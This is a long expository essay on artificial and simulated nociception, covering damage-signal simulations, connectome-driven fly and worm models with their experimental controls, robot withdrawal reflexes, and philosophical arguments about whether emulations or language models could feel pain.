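A population can lose many individuals while it evolves a response to damage, but a worker with one pair of knees has no such margin. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, asks how much a designed damage signal helps a single body that cannot be replaced. His main example is a floor layer, who in each period divides the working time among several jobs. The best-paid jobs put the most load on the knee, and the wear is permanent:

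new condition = old condition − (wear from the work / wear resistance)

Knees differ in how well they resist wear, and the worker never learns how resistant its own knee is. Its career ends when the knee is so worn that no available mix of jobs would meet a minimum output.

Leaving out noise and individual differences in sensitivity, the signal for each job is

signal = load on the knee × a factor that grows as the knee wears / a constant

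The worker feels a job's signal only while doing that job, so the worker can tell which job caused it. The same job produces a stronger signal as the knee deteriorates. In each period, the worker chooses the best-paid mix of jobs whose expected signal stays below 0.38.

The worker remembers an estimate of the signal from each job. If this memory doesn't last, a job the worker has stopped doing soon seems harmless again. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the worker does one job a day and avoids any job whose remembered signal is above 0.38.

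| Job | Pay | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 10 | 0.6 |
| Crouching | 9 | 0.5 |
| Standing | 7 | 0.2 |

On the first day the worker kneels, because kneeling pays best. On the second day it avoids kneeling and crouches instead. If it remembers only the previous day, by the third day it has forgotten that kneeling was harmful and kneels again. It then alternates between the two harmful jobs until its knee fails. A worker with lasting memory stands from the third day on.

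Maass simulated 2,000 knees, basing the rate of wear on published measurements of tissue loss.

| Worker | Average age at the end of working life | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal and lasting memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Gentle work from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The signal and memory together added 4.4 years to the life of the knees. A signal that the worker forgot after a day added only one year, so memory accounts for most of the gain. With both, 69.3% of the knees lasted longer and none wore out sooner.

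The gain from the signal depends heavily on the comparison. The worker without a signal does not know which jobs are gentle and does the best-paid work until the knee fails. Choosing gentle work from the first day adds 6.3 years, more than the signal does, although it earns less over the career. Maass excludes this policy from the main comparison because a lone individual could not know in advance which work is gentlest, though a real floor layer could ask an older colleague. Maass also trained agents across many simulated bodies, so they began their working lives with a general schedule for sparing the knee. For these agents, the signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54.

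Memory is not always an advantage either. A simulated care robot kept its safety certification for 323 months with the signal and 51 months without it, but memory shortened that time by 34 months. Maass concludes that a damage signal is worth having when the threat is unpredictable for the individual, easy to avoid and harmful if ignored. A simulated planetary rover, which did not meet these conditions, did little better with the signal than a rover that was simply cautious. All of these results assume that the signal reliably tracks wear, which is built into the model.

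Robot designers can test a programmed pain signal on hardware. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered a robot arm with ten pressure pads and converted the pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain is 0 below 6 hectopascals, 0.35 at 12 and 1 from 20 upwards. Fifteen people compared three reflexes: a fixed movement towards the arm's base, a movement modelled on human withdrawal that depended on where and how hard the arm was touched, and a movement directly away from the touched pad. They judged the fixed movement the safest, most natural and most human-like, and the one modelled on humans did not come first on any measure. The researchers suggest that people value predictability. The study measured people's opinions, not damage to the arm. The researchers set the pressure thresholds using preliminary trials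 on this robot, so its "pain" is pressure above a level they chose.

### From a connectome to a moving fly

With copied wiring, the designer no longer decides which neurons the signal reaches. Simulations that connect such a network to a body run in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, makes the matching sensory neurons fire.
2. Their spikes spread through the simulated nervous system along the connections in the animal's connectome.
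3. The program reads the firing of selected output neurons and converts it into movement.
4. The movement changes what the body touches, smells or sees, which changes the sensory input.

Only the connections in the second step come from the connectome. People have to design the rest, so a behaviour that seems to come from the wiring may come from their design instead.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a widely publicised simulation that combines a published model of about 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain with NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats.

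Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, work out how to move each leg. The brain model directs them through a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two types control turning, for example, and another controls forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. Eon Systems describes these choices as somewhat arbitrary, and says that vision does not yet have much influence on the fly's behaviour. The demonstration is therefore much stronger evidence that a brain model can select among ready-made behaviours than that the wiring can produce them.

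The inputs Eon describes are taste, smell, vision and touch on the antennae. They include bitter taste, which flies avoid, but no nociceptors. Neurons that detect a looming object activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the team had not yet implemented escape in the body.

### Fifteen pathways in an untrained fly network

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated the nerve cord as well as the brain and trained no part of the network. The network has 172,433 units, although 6,404 carry labels such as "glia" and are probably not neurons. Each unit is modeled as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 7 millivolts above rest. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection.

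Before giving the network a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose function in living flies was already known. For each, the researchers stimulated one group of neurons and measured the response of a target, such as a motor neuron. They used three safeguards:

- **Fixed criteria.** They wrote down beforehand what would count as success. The target had to fire at least 0.10 spikes per second faster than without stimulation, and also exceed a margin based on its unstimulated activity.
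- **An undriven control.** They ran the same network without stimulating the pathway, because some neurons might fire anyway.
- **A rewired network.** They shuffled the partners of every neuron but preserved how many connections each neuron made and received, whether it excited or inhibited others, and how strong its outgoing connections were. A pathway passed only if its effect in the rewired network was less than half its effect in the original.

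The rewired network is a control for the possibility that any network with so many strong connections would have carried some activity to the target.

| Outcome | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar taste triggering feeding; bitter taste suppressing it; two combinations of looming detectors exciting an escape neuron; two types of steering neuron; grooming with the front legs |
| Passed in part or with additions (4) | Escape neuron to jump muscle; another steering neuron; forward walking; backward walking |
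| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs triggering feeding; one type of looming detector at low stimulation; two other visual pathways |

Escape from a looming object is the closest of these to nociception, because it protects the fly from harm. The looming detectors called LPLC2 supply 6.5% of the input to the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers a rapid take-off. Stimulating them made the giant fibre fire at 44.7 spikes per second, but in the rewired network it stayed silent.

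The giant fibre then failed to excite the motor neuron for the jump. In living flies, gap junctions link the two. These channels let current pass directly between cells, but this connectome does not record them. The giant fibre's 13 chemical synapses provide only 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. The researchers added a connection on each side to stand in for the gap junctions, and the motor neuron responded once that connection was as strong as about 104 synapses.

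Missing background activity explains other difficulties. Some steering neurons turn a fly by reducing activity in the legs on one side, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. When the researchers added random input of 2 spikes per second to every neuron, these steering neurons did reduce leg activity on their own side. But the same input also pushed the response to sugar below the threshold for success.

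The score of seven passes out of 15 may be slightly too high. The two successful types of steering neuron increased leg activity on the stimulated side, as the criterion required, but in the simulated body this turns the fly the wrong way. The sugar result is also less independent than the others, because the network's parameters come from an earlier brain model whose makers had set the strength of a synapse so that sugar would activate the same feeding neuron. The tests are still far more informative than a video of a fly walking to a banana, because a reader can see which pathways failed and why.

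### Navigation and the hand-written rule

Minnick and colleagues' network guided the fly to 95% of 32 odour sources in the NeuroMechFly body, compared with 18% for the rewired network. They concluded that navigation "needs the measured wiring". In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the simulation to find out what produced the navigation. His fly reached 22.8 sources on average, fewer than the original's 30.25, but rewiring again reduced the number sharply, to 6.2.

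A hand-written rule calculated each of the fly's turns by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network gave the rule one number, the balance between neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. With the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk, although the network still produced that number. Muñoz Arias then fixed the number at +1 for every network.

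| Network, with the number fixed at +1 | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 23.5 |
| Rewired | 22.9 |
| Without the mushroom body's main neurons | 24.8 |

Rewiring had impaired navigation because it changed one number, and the steering never depended on the connectome. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the rule computes the turn, but readers could easily take their headline claim to mean something stronger. A simulation of nociception could mislead in the same way. If a programmer wrote a rule that steered the simulated fly away from heat whenever certain neurons fired, the fly would avoid heat and a rewired fly might not, even though the connectome contributed only an on-off signal.

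Muñoz Arias also found a leg reflex that did not depend on such a rule. When he pushed a joint of the simulated leg, neurons that sense joint position excited the motor neurons that resist the push. He compared the original network with two kinds of shuffled network. In one, he exchanged partners only among neurons of the same type. In the other, he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts. These controls are stricter than Minnick's because they preserve more of the original wiring. With most types of simulated muscle or motor, the reflex was stronger in the original network than in any of the shuffled ones. A withdrawal reflex would be a natural next test, but his simulated fly has no nociceptors.

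### Simulations that drive a worm's nociceptors

Neither fly project appears to have tested a nociceptive pathway. Minnick's team stimulated whole classes of sensory neurons to map which regions responded, but none of the 15 tested pathways starts with a nociceptor. No published simulation seems to drive the C4da nociceptors of the fruit fly larva either, even though their circuit is among the best mapped in any animal.

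*Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics* (2013) describes a model of the whole neural network of the worm *C. elegans* in which a rhythmic current drives ASHR, the right-hand nociceptor of the ASH pair. ASHR's voltage changed on a different timescale when the neuron was connected to the network than when it was isolated, so the rest of the network was influencing it. The simulation illustrates how activity spreads, but it does not test whether the worm would back away.

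The model in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) comes closer to simulating behaviour. Morrison and Young simulated 15 neurons that control forward and backward crawling, and used recordings from real worms to supply the activity of 112 others. They counted the worm as reversing when the neurons for reversing were clearly more active than those for moving forward. Increasing the activity of ASH, a nociceptor that triggers escape, made these reversals more frequent and longer, as expected.

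That result is weaker than it looks. The connectome supplied the strengths of the gap junctions, but for chemical synapses it determined only which neurons could connect. Morrison and Young estimated the strength of each chemical synapse, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, by fitting the model to the recordings. If ASH tended to be active when the recorded worms reversed, the fit would probably make ASH promote reversal. The wiring alone would make that effect less certain, because ASH connects to the command neurons for crawling backwards but also to AVB, a command neuron for crawling forwards (*Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks*).

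Neither simulation of ASH has a body. Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, connected a 279-neuron worm network to simulated muscles and a flexible body whose posture feeds back to the neurons. They report that a stimulus during crawling can produce avoidance. With a model like this, researchers can follow a signal from a sensory neuron to the bending of the body without fitting the strength of each synapse to one behaviour.

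Other simulated worms avoid or withdraw from stimuli without using nociceptors. In *SIM-CE* (2017), touch neurons drive the worm's response to a tap on its dish. *Dissection of a sensorimotor circuit underlying pathogen aversion in C. elegans* describes stimulating AWB neurons, which help worms avoid harmful bacteria, in a model of the whole neural network. The motor neurons barely responded, and the voltage of one changed by at most 0.014 millivolts. The researchers still found the model useful for predicting which other neurons belonged to the circuit, but the weak response is a reason to confirm its predictions in living worms.

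### How to test a nociceptive pathway

Minnick's safeguards would suit a test of the fruit fly larva's rolling escape, in which signals from the C4da nociceptors pass through Basin neurons, among others, to the command-like Goro neurons. A hypothetical test could go as follows:

1. Build the network from the larva's connectome, choose all its parameters from published work, and do not adjust them afterwards.
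2. Write down the criteria. For example, stimulating the C4da neurons must raise Goro's firing rate by at least 0.10 spikes per second and by at least half of its unstimulated rate. The effect must be less than half as large in the rewired network.
3. Run the network with and without stimulation of the C4da neurons, using several random seeds.
4. Repeat both runs in rewired networks.
5. Silence the Basin neurons and check that Goro responds less, since larvae without working Basins roll less.

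Invented results show how the controls would affect the verdict.

| Network | Goro without stimulation (spikes per second) | Goro with stimulation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Rewired, first scenario | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Rewired, second scenario | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

In the first scenario the pathway passes because the effect in the rewired network, 1.0, is less than half of 5.0. In the second it fails, even though Goro fires vigorously in the original network, because Goro fires almost as much in the rewired one. The run without stimulation is just as important. In Minnick's untuned network, brief input to the smell neurons left about two thirds of the neurons in one part of the mushroom body firing after the input ended. If Goro behaved like that, an experimenter who skipped the run without stimulation could mistake its ongoing activity for a response to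 the nociceptors.

Rewiring the entire network is a fairly weak control, so the experimenter should also exchange partners only within each cell type, as Muñoz Arias did. He used five shuffled networks for each comparison. Even if the original were no different from them, it would have a one-in-three chance of giving the highest or lowest of the six results, so more shuffles would be better.

Two more stimuli would test whether the network distinguishes harm from other input. The larva's C3da cold receptors also excite Basin neurons, but cold makes the animal contract instead of roll, so stimulating these receptors should activate Goro less. Activating C4da neurons together with vibration-sensitive neurons should activate Goro more, since living larvae are then more likely to roll. Boivin and colleagues describe a group of neurons called DP-ilp7 that could provide another check. These neurons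 influence the response to harsh touch, but activating them experimentally does not cause rolling. If activating them alone produced rolling commands in the simulation, it would be a sign that something in the simulation was wrong.

Nociception also involves encoding, which a single strong stimulus cannot test. The experimenter would have to stimulate the C4da neurons at several rates and check whether the neurons after them fire faster when the input is stronger. Even then, the simulation would leave out the nociceptor's own encoding, because the experimenter sets its firing rate. A model of the nociceptor's ion channels, like the one for the larva's cold receptors, could calculate realistic firing rates from a temperature. *Modeling Behavioral Experiment Interaction and Environmental Stimuli for a Synthetic C. elegans* (Mujika, Leškovský and colleagues, 2017) addresses this earlier step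 in the worm by modelling the effects of many kinds of stimulus on the sensory organs.

A failure would be hard to interpret. Sugar on the leg makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but in Muñoz Arias's simulations of two connectomes, it never activated the feeding neuron. The shortest routes to that neuron have three or four steps, and the signal fades along them. The route from C4da to Goro also has several steps, so silence in Goro might reflect the simplified synapses more than the larva itself. A pass would show that the wiring can carry the signal as far as Goro. *Neural circuits driving larval locomotion in Drosophila* notes that it is still unclear how Goro starts the rolling movement, so a pass would not yet amount to a simulated escape.

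### What a fixed wiring diagram leaves out

After an injury, nociceptors and dorsal horn neurons respond more strongly. A simulated network whose neurons and synapses have fixed properties cannot reproduce this. Once activity from earlier burns has died away, it responds to the tenth burn as it did to the first, apart from random variation. It therefore has no lasting sensitisation, and nothing that corresponds to hyperalgesia or allodynia. It also cannot become less responsive with experience, as larvae do when raised on food containing noxious chemicals.

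Neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that alter how neurons respond, are also missing. Eon's team lists hunger, arousal and hormones among the influences its fly lacks, so a simulated fly would respond to heat the same way whether starving or well fed.

A model built from a wiring diagram can also get the sensitivity of the nociceptor itself wrong. Krzyzanowski, Woldemariam and colleagues (2016), in *Aversive Behavior in the Nematode C. elegans Is Modulated by cGMP*, found that the avoidance ASH produces is reduced by an enzyme in other cells that makes cGMP, a small messenger molecule. Producing cGMP inside ASH was enough to make ASH less sensitive. A network of gap junctions takes part in this control. The worm's connectome includes gap junctions, but models usually treat them only as paths for electric current and so would miss a chemical messenger that passed through them.

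The fly networks have no gap junctions (electrical synapses) unless someone adds them. Their absence could distort the strength of an escape as well as prevent it. Worms respond to a noxious stimulus on the head with a short reversal, a long reversal or a sharp turn. *OFF-responses of interneurons optimize avoidance behaviors depending on stimulus strength* reports that electrical synapses help match the behaviour to the strength of the stimulus.

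Researchers can restore some plasticity to a simulated brain. Minnick and colleagues let certain synapses in the mushroom body weaken when a reinforcement signal, standing in for dopamine, arrived while the simulated fly was smelling an odour. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it.

In the original network taken from the connectome, however, reinforcement without the odour had almost the same effect. The relevant neurons were firing all the time, so the flies had not learned a link between the odour and the reinforcement. The team then reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, an adjustment that was not based on the connectome, and these neurons fired mainly in response to odour. After this change, all 20 flies stayed away from the source when reinforcement had been paired with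 the odour, and all 20 approached it after reinforcement alone.

The team also switched the reinforcement on by hand. In a living fly, dopamine neurons deliver it, and the team suggests letting the network's own dopamine neurons do this in future. Researchers could then simulate learning from harm by stimulating the simulated fly's nociceptors while it smelled an odour, and test whether the signals reached the dopamine neurons and made the fly avoid that odour later.

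## Whether simulated nociception is real nociception and whether it could hurt

Suppose a researcher stimulates the C4da nociceptors of a simulated fruit fly larva, the Goro neurons fire, and the simulated body rolls. We can ask whether the computer performed nociception or only calculated what nociception would do, and whether the simulated larva felt pain. These questions need separate arguments because nociceptors can fire in people who feel nothing, and a simulation might likewise perform nociception without feeling anything.

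### The case for calling it nociception

The argument that a simulation can perform nociception has three premises:

1. Nociception is the function of encoding noxious stimuli.
2. Anything with the right causal organisation performs that function, whatever its material.
3. An accurate simulation of a nociceptive system has that organisation.

The first premise conflicts with IASP's definition, which restricts nociception to neural processes. A simulated neuron is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, so the definition excludes it along with the wounded plant. This exclusion reflects how physiologists use the word, and anyone who prefers a functional definition can drop "neural" and go on to the other premises.

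A system's causal organisation is the pattern of which states cause which others. In a nociceptive system, heat above a threshold increases the activity of one part, more heat increases it further, and that activity triggers protective movement. A heat sensor, a chip and a motor can together have the same pattern. The second premise is plausible for a function like encoding, just as mercury and electronic thermometers both measure temperature.

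The third premise can hold even though a computer typically updates its simulated neurons a few at a time, while real neurons all act at once. If an experimenter silences the simulated Basin neurons and Goro then fires less, Goro's activity depends on theirs, as it does in the larva. Existing simulations fall short for more practical reasons, such as omitting gap junctions and keeping synapse strengths fixed.

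### Searle's storm

In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes simulating a process from duplicating it. A simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated fire does not burn down a warehouse. Searle asks why anyone would expect a simulated mind to be different.

Simulating some processes also carries them out. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, because addition is a relation between inputs and outputs. The same isn't true of a storm, which has to move actual air and water. Nociception is like addition in that encoding is a relation between a stimulus and a signal, but it is also like a storm, because the stimulus has to be something that can do harm.

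Searle also argues that the information in a computer exists only for the people who interpret it. Suppose a program calculates a nociceptor's firing rate as 4 × (x − 43), where x stands for skin temperature. A programmer could rename x "share price" and the program would run exactly as before, so nothing inside the computer makes x a temperature. But if x comes from a thermometer in a robot's hand, it tracks temperature whatever the programmer calls it, because touching a hot pan raises it.

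Searle would deny that this connection gives the robot a mind. He imagines sitting inside a robot's head and following rules for shuffling symbols. Some symbols come from a camera and others move the limbs, but he never learns what any of them mean. His objection is to claims about understanding, which physiologists do not require for nociception. The fibres that Edward Perl recorded in cats encoded damaging pressure without any understanding of it. Searle's argument therefore matters much more for pain than for nociception.

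### A simulated worm and a robot that can break

By IASP's definition, a noxious stimulus damages or threatens tissue, and a simulated worm has none.

| System | What its damage signal responds to | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Living worm | Heat, acid or pressure | Its tissue |
| Simulated worm | Numbers that stand for heat, acid or pressure | Nothing outside the program |
| Robot with damage sensors | Actual heat or load | Its joints, motors and covering |
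| Robot controlled by a simulated worm's neurons | Actual heat or load, converted into input for those neurons | Its joints, motors and covering |

The researchers who build a simulation decide which number counts as damage. A defender of the simulated worm could reply that the damage still has consequences within the program, such as a shorter career for Maass's worker or fewer offspring for Acerbi and Parisi's organisms. But if Acerbi and Parisi had awarded points for moving while "damaged", the same state would have helped the organism. A robot's designer doesn't have this freedom, because an overheated motor burns out regardless of the scoring.

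Nociception requires both a breakable body and a signal that tracks what threatens that body. Babayeva and colleagues' robot arm does not meet the second requirement, because they did not base its "pain" thresholds on where the arm starts to break. A strain sensor whose signal increased as a joint approached its limit would be a better candidate.

A robot controlled by a simulated worm is feasible. In 2014 Timothy Busbice connected a simulation of the *C. elegans* neural network to a Lego robot, with a sonar sensor in place of the worm's nose, and the robot stopped when the sensor detected an obstacle. A heat sensor connected to the simulated ASH neurons would let them detect heat that could melt the robot. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, regards the lack of a body as a minor obstacle to copying a mind, because supplying inputs, outputs and some objects to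 interact with is far easier than copying a brain.

Under a functional definition, a robot performs nociception if a graded signal of real threats to its body guides its protective movements. A simulated worm meets this definition only within its simulated world, where the designers decided what counts as harm. We can call the robot's process "artificial nociception" without changing the physiologists' definition or taking a position on whether the robot feels anything.

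### The case that an accurate emulation would feel pain

An emulation copies the internal mechanisms of a particular nervous system. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's description of software with an internal causal structure "essentially the same as the original brain". The argument that such software could feel pain also has three premises:

1. The original animal feels pain.
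2. Whether a system feels pain depends only on its causal organisation.
3. The emulation reproduces that organisation in enough detail.

For a fruit fly larva, all three premises are uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first a 10% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 40% chance if both are true. The argument then supports a 2% chance that the emulated larva feels pain. Doubts about whether the animal feels pain also apply to its emulation. An emulated mouse would be a much stronger candidate for feeling pain.

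The second premise is a form of functionalism, the view that a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes. The philosopher David Chalmers defends functionalism about experience with a thought experiment that works well for pain. A surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. The patient has a burned hand and keeps complaining about it exactly as before. If the chips could not support pain, the pain would either vanish at a single replacement or fade while the patient still insisted that it was just as bad. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the pain would remain.

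That conclusion depends on trusting the patient's reports. A critic can reply that the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not the pain fades, so the reports no longer count as evidence. The thought experiment is still persuasive, because the critic has to accept that someone could be completely and permanently wrong about being in agony.

Chomanski also quotes a shorter argument by Tyler Bancroft. Bancroft argues that brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe them to any level of precision, and a computer can solve the equations, so people must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. The argument establishes that possibility but not much more, because a computer can also solve the equations for a storm without producing a real storm.

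### Biology and integrated information

Mandelbaum explains that whether software could feel pain depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the system has a thought about that state. On global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Software could satisfy either condition. But on the biological theory, which Mandelbaum associates with the philosopher Ned Block, experience depends on the particular machinery of nervous systems, including the exchange between electrical and chemical signals, so a digital emulation would feel nothing, however closely it reproduced an animal's behavior.

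Block argues that experience cannot simply be access, partly on the basis of experiments in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can report three or four letters from any row that the experimenter picks afterwards, but only three or four in total without that cue. Block infers that they experience all twelve letters and have access to only a few. Other researchers dispute this reading. Even if it is right, it counts against defining experience by what a person can report, and leaves open whether some other functional property is responsible for experience.

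Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true. His more immediate objection is that a connectome leaves out neuromodulators, which can switch whole circuits on or off. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Morphine can likewise make a burn bother someone less within minutes, so a wiring diagram alone cannot determine how much the burn bothers them.

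A functionalist can accept all this and add the missing chemistry to the simulation. Mandelbaum calls this position "subneural functionalism" and notes that emulation becomes much harder as the necessary detail becomes finer. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that an emulation built from a connectome alone would feel pain, but a much weaker reason to doubt that software ever could.

He also suggests that an emulation without feelings might lack motivation and so do nothing. Acerbi and Parisi's simulated organisms are evidence against this as a general claim, since they look for food and rest when damaged, and hardly anyone thinks they feel. Mandelbaum allows for machines that act because a designer gave them a goal. But if a circuit makes a larva roll away from heat, a copy of that circuit should make the emulated larva do the same, whether or not the emulation wants anything.

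Searle argues that even a simulation of every synapse in a brain would not understand anything. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand anything, and readers may find it even more absurd that they would be in pain. But a single neuron does not feel pain either, so the absence of pain in the parts does not show that the whole cannot feel it. Searle thinks a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He allows that another material might have them, as a diesel engine can match a petrol engine, but he does not say which powers matter.

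Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more exact answer. It ties consciousness to phi, which is roughly how far the cause-and-effect structure of a physical system exceeds that of its separate parts. Phi is measured on the hardware, so the program makes little difference. In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a network of four units and a simple computer that simulated it. The computer reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, but by their measure the computer consisted of small fragments with little integration.

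If Tononi is right, an emulated mouse on an ordinary computer would feel no pain, but the same network built from physically connected artificial neurons might. One reason to be cautious about his theory is that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher phi than a human brain, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

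### Dennett on the ordinary concept of pain

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Dennett (1978) imagines trying to answer a sceptic by "actually writing a pain program, or designing a pain-feeling robot". He concludes that the project fails because people hold beliefs about pain that cannot all be true, a problem that has little to do with computers. No machine could satisfy all of those beliefs.

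Two beliefs about pain are that it is awful by nature and that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. Yet some patients on morphine sincerely say that they are still in pain but do not mind it. Either they are right and pain need not be awful, or they are wrong about being in pain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes another tension, between treating a pain as something located in the body and treating it as an experience. If the cook puts a burned finger in his mouth, the pain is in the finger and the finger is in the mouth, but nobody would say he has a pain in his mouth.

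Dennett recommends giving up the demand that pain have every feature people attribute to it, and letting brain science determine which states normally produce its effects. A robot could then have those states, and he thinks thoughtful people would not kick it. His argument is a convincing criticism of the ordinary concept of pain, but it does not remove the worry about machines, because someone can drop the claim that people are never wrong about their pain and still ask whether a robot has unpleasant experiences.

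### Blum and Blum's competition for the stage

A damage signal in a simulated organism usually has one effect, such as stopping the organism from moving. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021) proposes the Conscious Turing Machine, a design, based on global workspace theory, in which a strong signal takes over the whole system.

The machine has a very large number of processors, each with its own speciality, and a short-term memory that holds one item at a time. At every step each processor submits an item with an intensity and a positive or negative weight. The items compete in pairs, like players in a knockout tournament, and the machine broadcasts the winner to every processor. In the simplest version, an item's chance of winning is

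its own intensity / the total intensity of all items

Suppose three processors submit items with intensities 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth submits a damage report. If each item's chance of winning is proportional to its intensity, a damage report with intensity 4 wins 4 / 10, or 40%, of the time. At intensity 54 it wins 54 / 60, or 90%, of the time, which leaves 10% for the other three items combined.

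Blum and Blum describe extreme pain as a negative item so intense that almost nothing else reaches short-term memory. Every processor then devotes time to reducing the pain, in proportion to its intensity. The processor for recognising faces, for instance, records which faces are present and whether they make the pain better or worse. An item above a fixed intensity also interrupts every processor's current work. Chronic pain makes it harder for other items to reach short-term memory but does not shut them out. Blum and Blum add that fear intensifies pain and that the two can sustain each other.

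This lets a damage signal affect attention, memory and planning. It could also explain why a soldier under fire feels no wound, if something more intense keeps taking priority. But interrupts also make an ordinary computer's processor suspend its work, and few people think those hurt. Blum and Blum therefore rely on further features, including a rich internal language and a model of the world in which the machine labels itself as conscious. They admit they cannot prove the machine would feel anything. They also note that it has a positive phi, although on Tononi's theory the value would depend on the hardware running the design.

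Blum and Blum describe today's robots as "pain-asymbolic", like patients who recognise their pain but do not suffer from it. The comparison credits robots with too much, because these patients report a sensation, and a robot's damage signal gives no reason to think that the robot has one. Blum and Blum also write that children with asymbolia rarely live past the age of three. That can't be true of everyone who doesn't suffer from pain, since McDermott and colleagues examined three adults who had felt no pain since birth.

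### Markers that a designer built in

In the mirror test, an animal shows self-awareness by recognising its reflection. Blum and Blum point out in a footnote that it is easy to build a machine that passes the test and has no self-awareness. They conclude that any test for pain in a machine has to take into account how the machine works.

The same reasoning applies to the eight criteria for animals. If a designer programs a robot to guard a damaged arm, the robot will guard it whether or not it feels anything. The probability of guarding is 1 in both cases, so observing it doesn't change the odds that the robot feels pain.

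| Why the system shows the marker | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A designer programmed it | A robot arm that withdraws from pressure | The designer's aims |
| Selection or training rewarded it | Simulated organisms that rest when damaged | The scoring rule |
| Researchers copied it from an animal | An emulated octopus that tends a wound | The accuracy of the copy |
| A program learned it from human writing | A language model that avoids described pain | How people write about pain |

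At least for a functionalist, the more accurately an emulation copies an octopus, the more of the evidence about the original octopus applies to it. The emulated octopus's wound-tending adds no new evidence about feeling, and neither would speech. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that researchers may need a human emulation that they can ask whether it is in pain. An accurate emulation of a person with a burned hand would say yes, because the person would. Sceptics and functionalists would both predict that answer, so it could not show which of them is right.

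Behaviour that nobody programmed, rewarded or copied would be better evidence, but someone would still have to examine the mechanism behind it before treating it as a marker. If Maass's worker found a way to block its damage signal, for example, it might look like an injured animal seeking a painkiller, when it could just have learned that a lower signal lets it do better-paid work.

A mechanical explanation weakens a marker of pain when the mechanism exists to produce that marker. Searle holds that people would stop attributing a mind to a robot once they knew that a program explained its behaviour. That is too strong, because a complete account of a dog's neurons would also explain its behaviour, and nobody would conclude that the dog feels nothing.

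### Language models and described pain

In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Jonathan Birch, tested several language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from human writing. They gave each model a game in which the stated aim was to score points, told it that the highest-scoring option would also cause it pain, and varied the stated intensity of the pain. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose the highest-scoring option when the described pain was mild and switched away from it once the pain passed a certain intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided that option however mild the described pain was.

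This resembles the trade-off criterion for animals, but the bumblebees landed on feeders that were actually hot, while the models only read that an option would hurt. The models had no nociceptors and no damaged part, so there was no noxious stimulus to encode. Human writing often describes people accepting a small pain for a reward and refusing a large one, and a model could learn that pattern without feeling anything. The result is therefore almost no evidence of pain in the models, and none against it.

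A later experiment, by Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung in 2025, relied less on what models say about imagined pain. They let models move around a virtual environment and compared their choices with the preferences they had stated. The two often agreed, but the models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that should not have mattered. Agreement between stated preferences and choices makes it more likely that a model has stable preferences, but it does not establish whether anything feels good or bad to the model.

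### Sandberg's principle for emulated animals

Nobody can yet settle whether an emulation would feel pain, so researchers need a rule for how to treat emulated animals in the meantime. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports his advice to assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental life as the original and to treat it the same way. Under this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel if doing so to a real mouse is.

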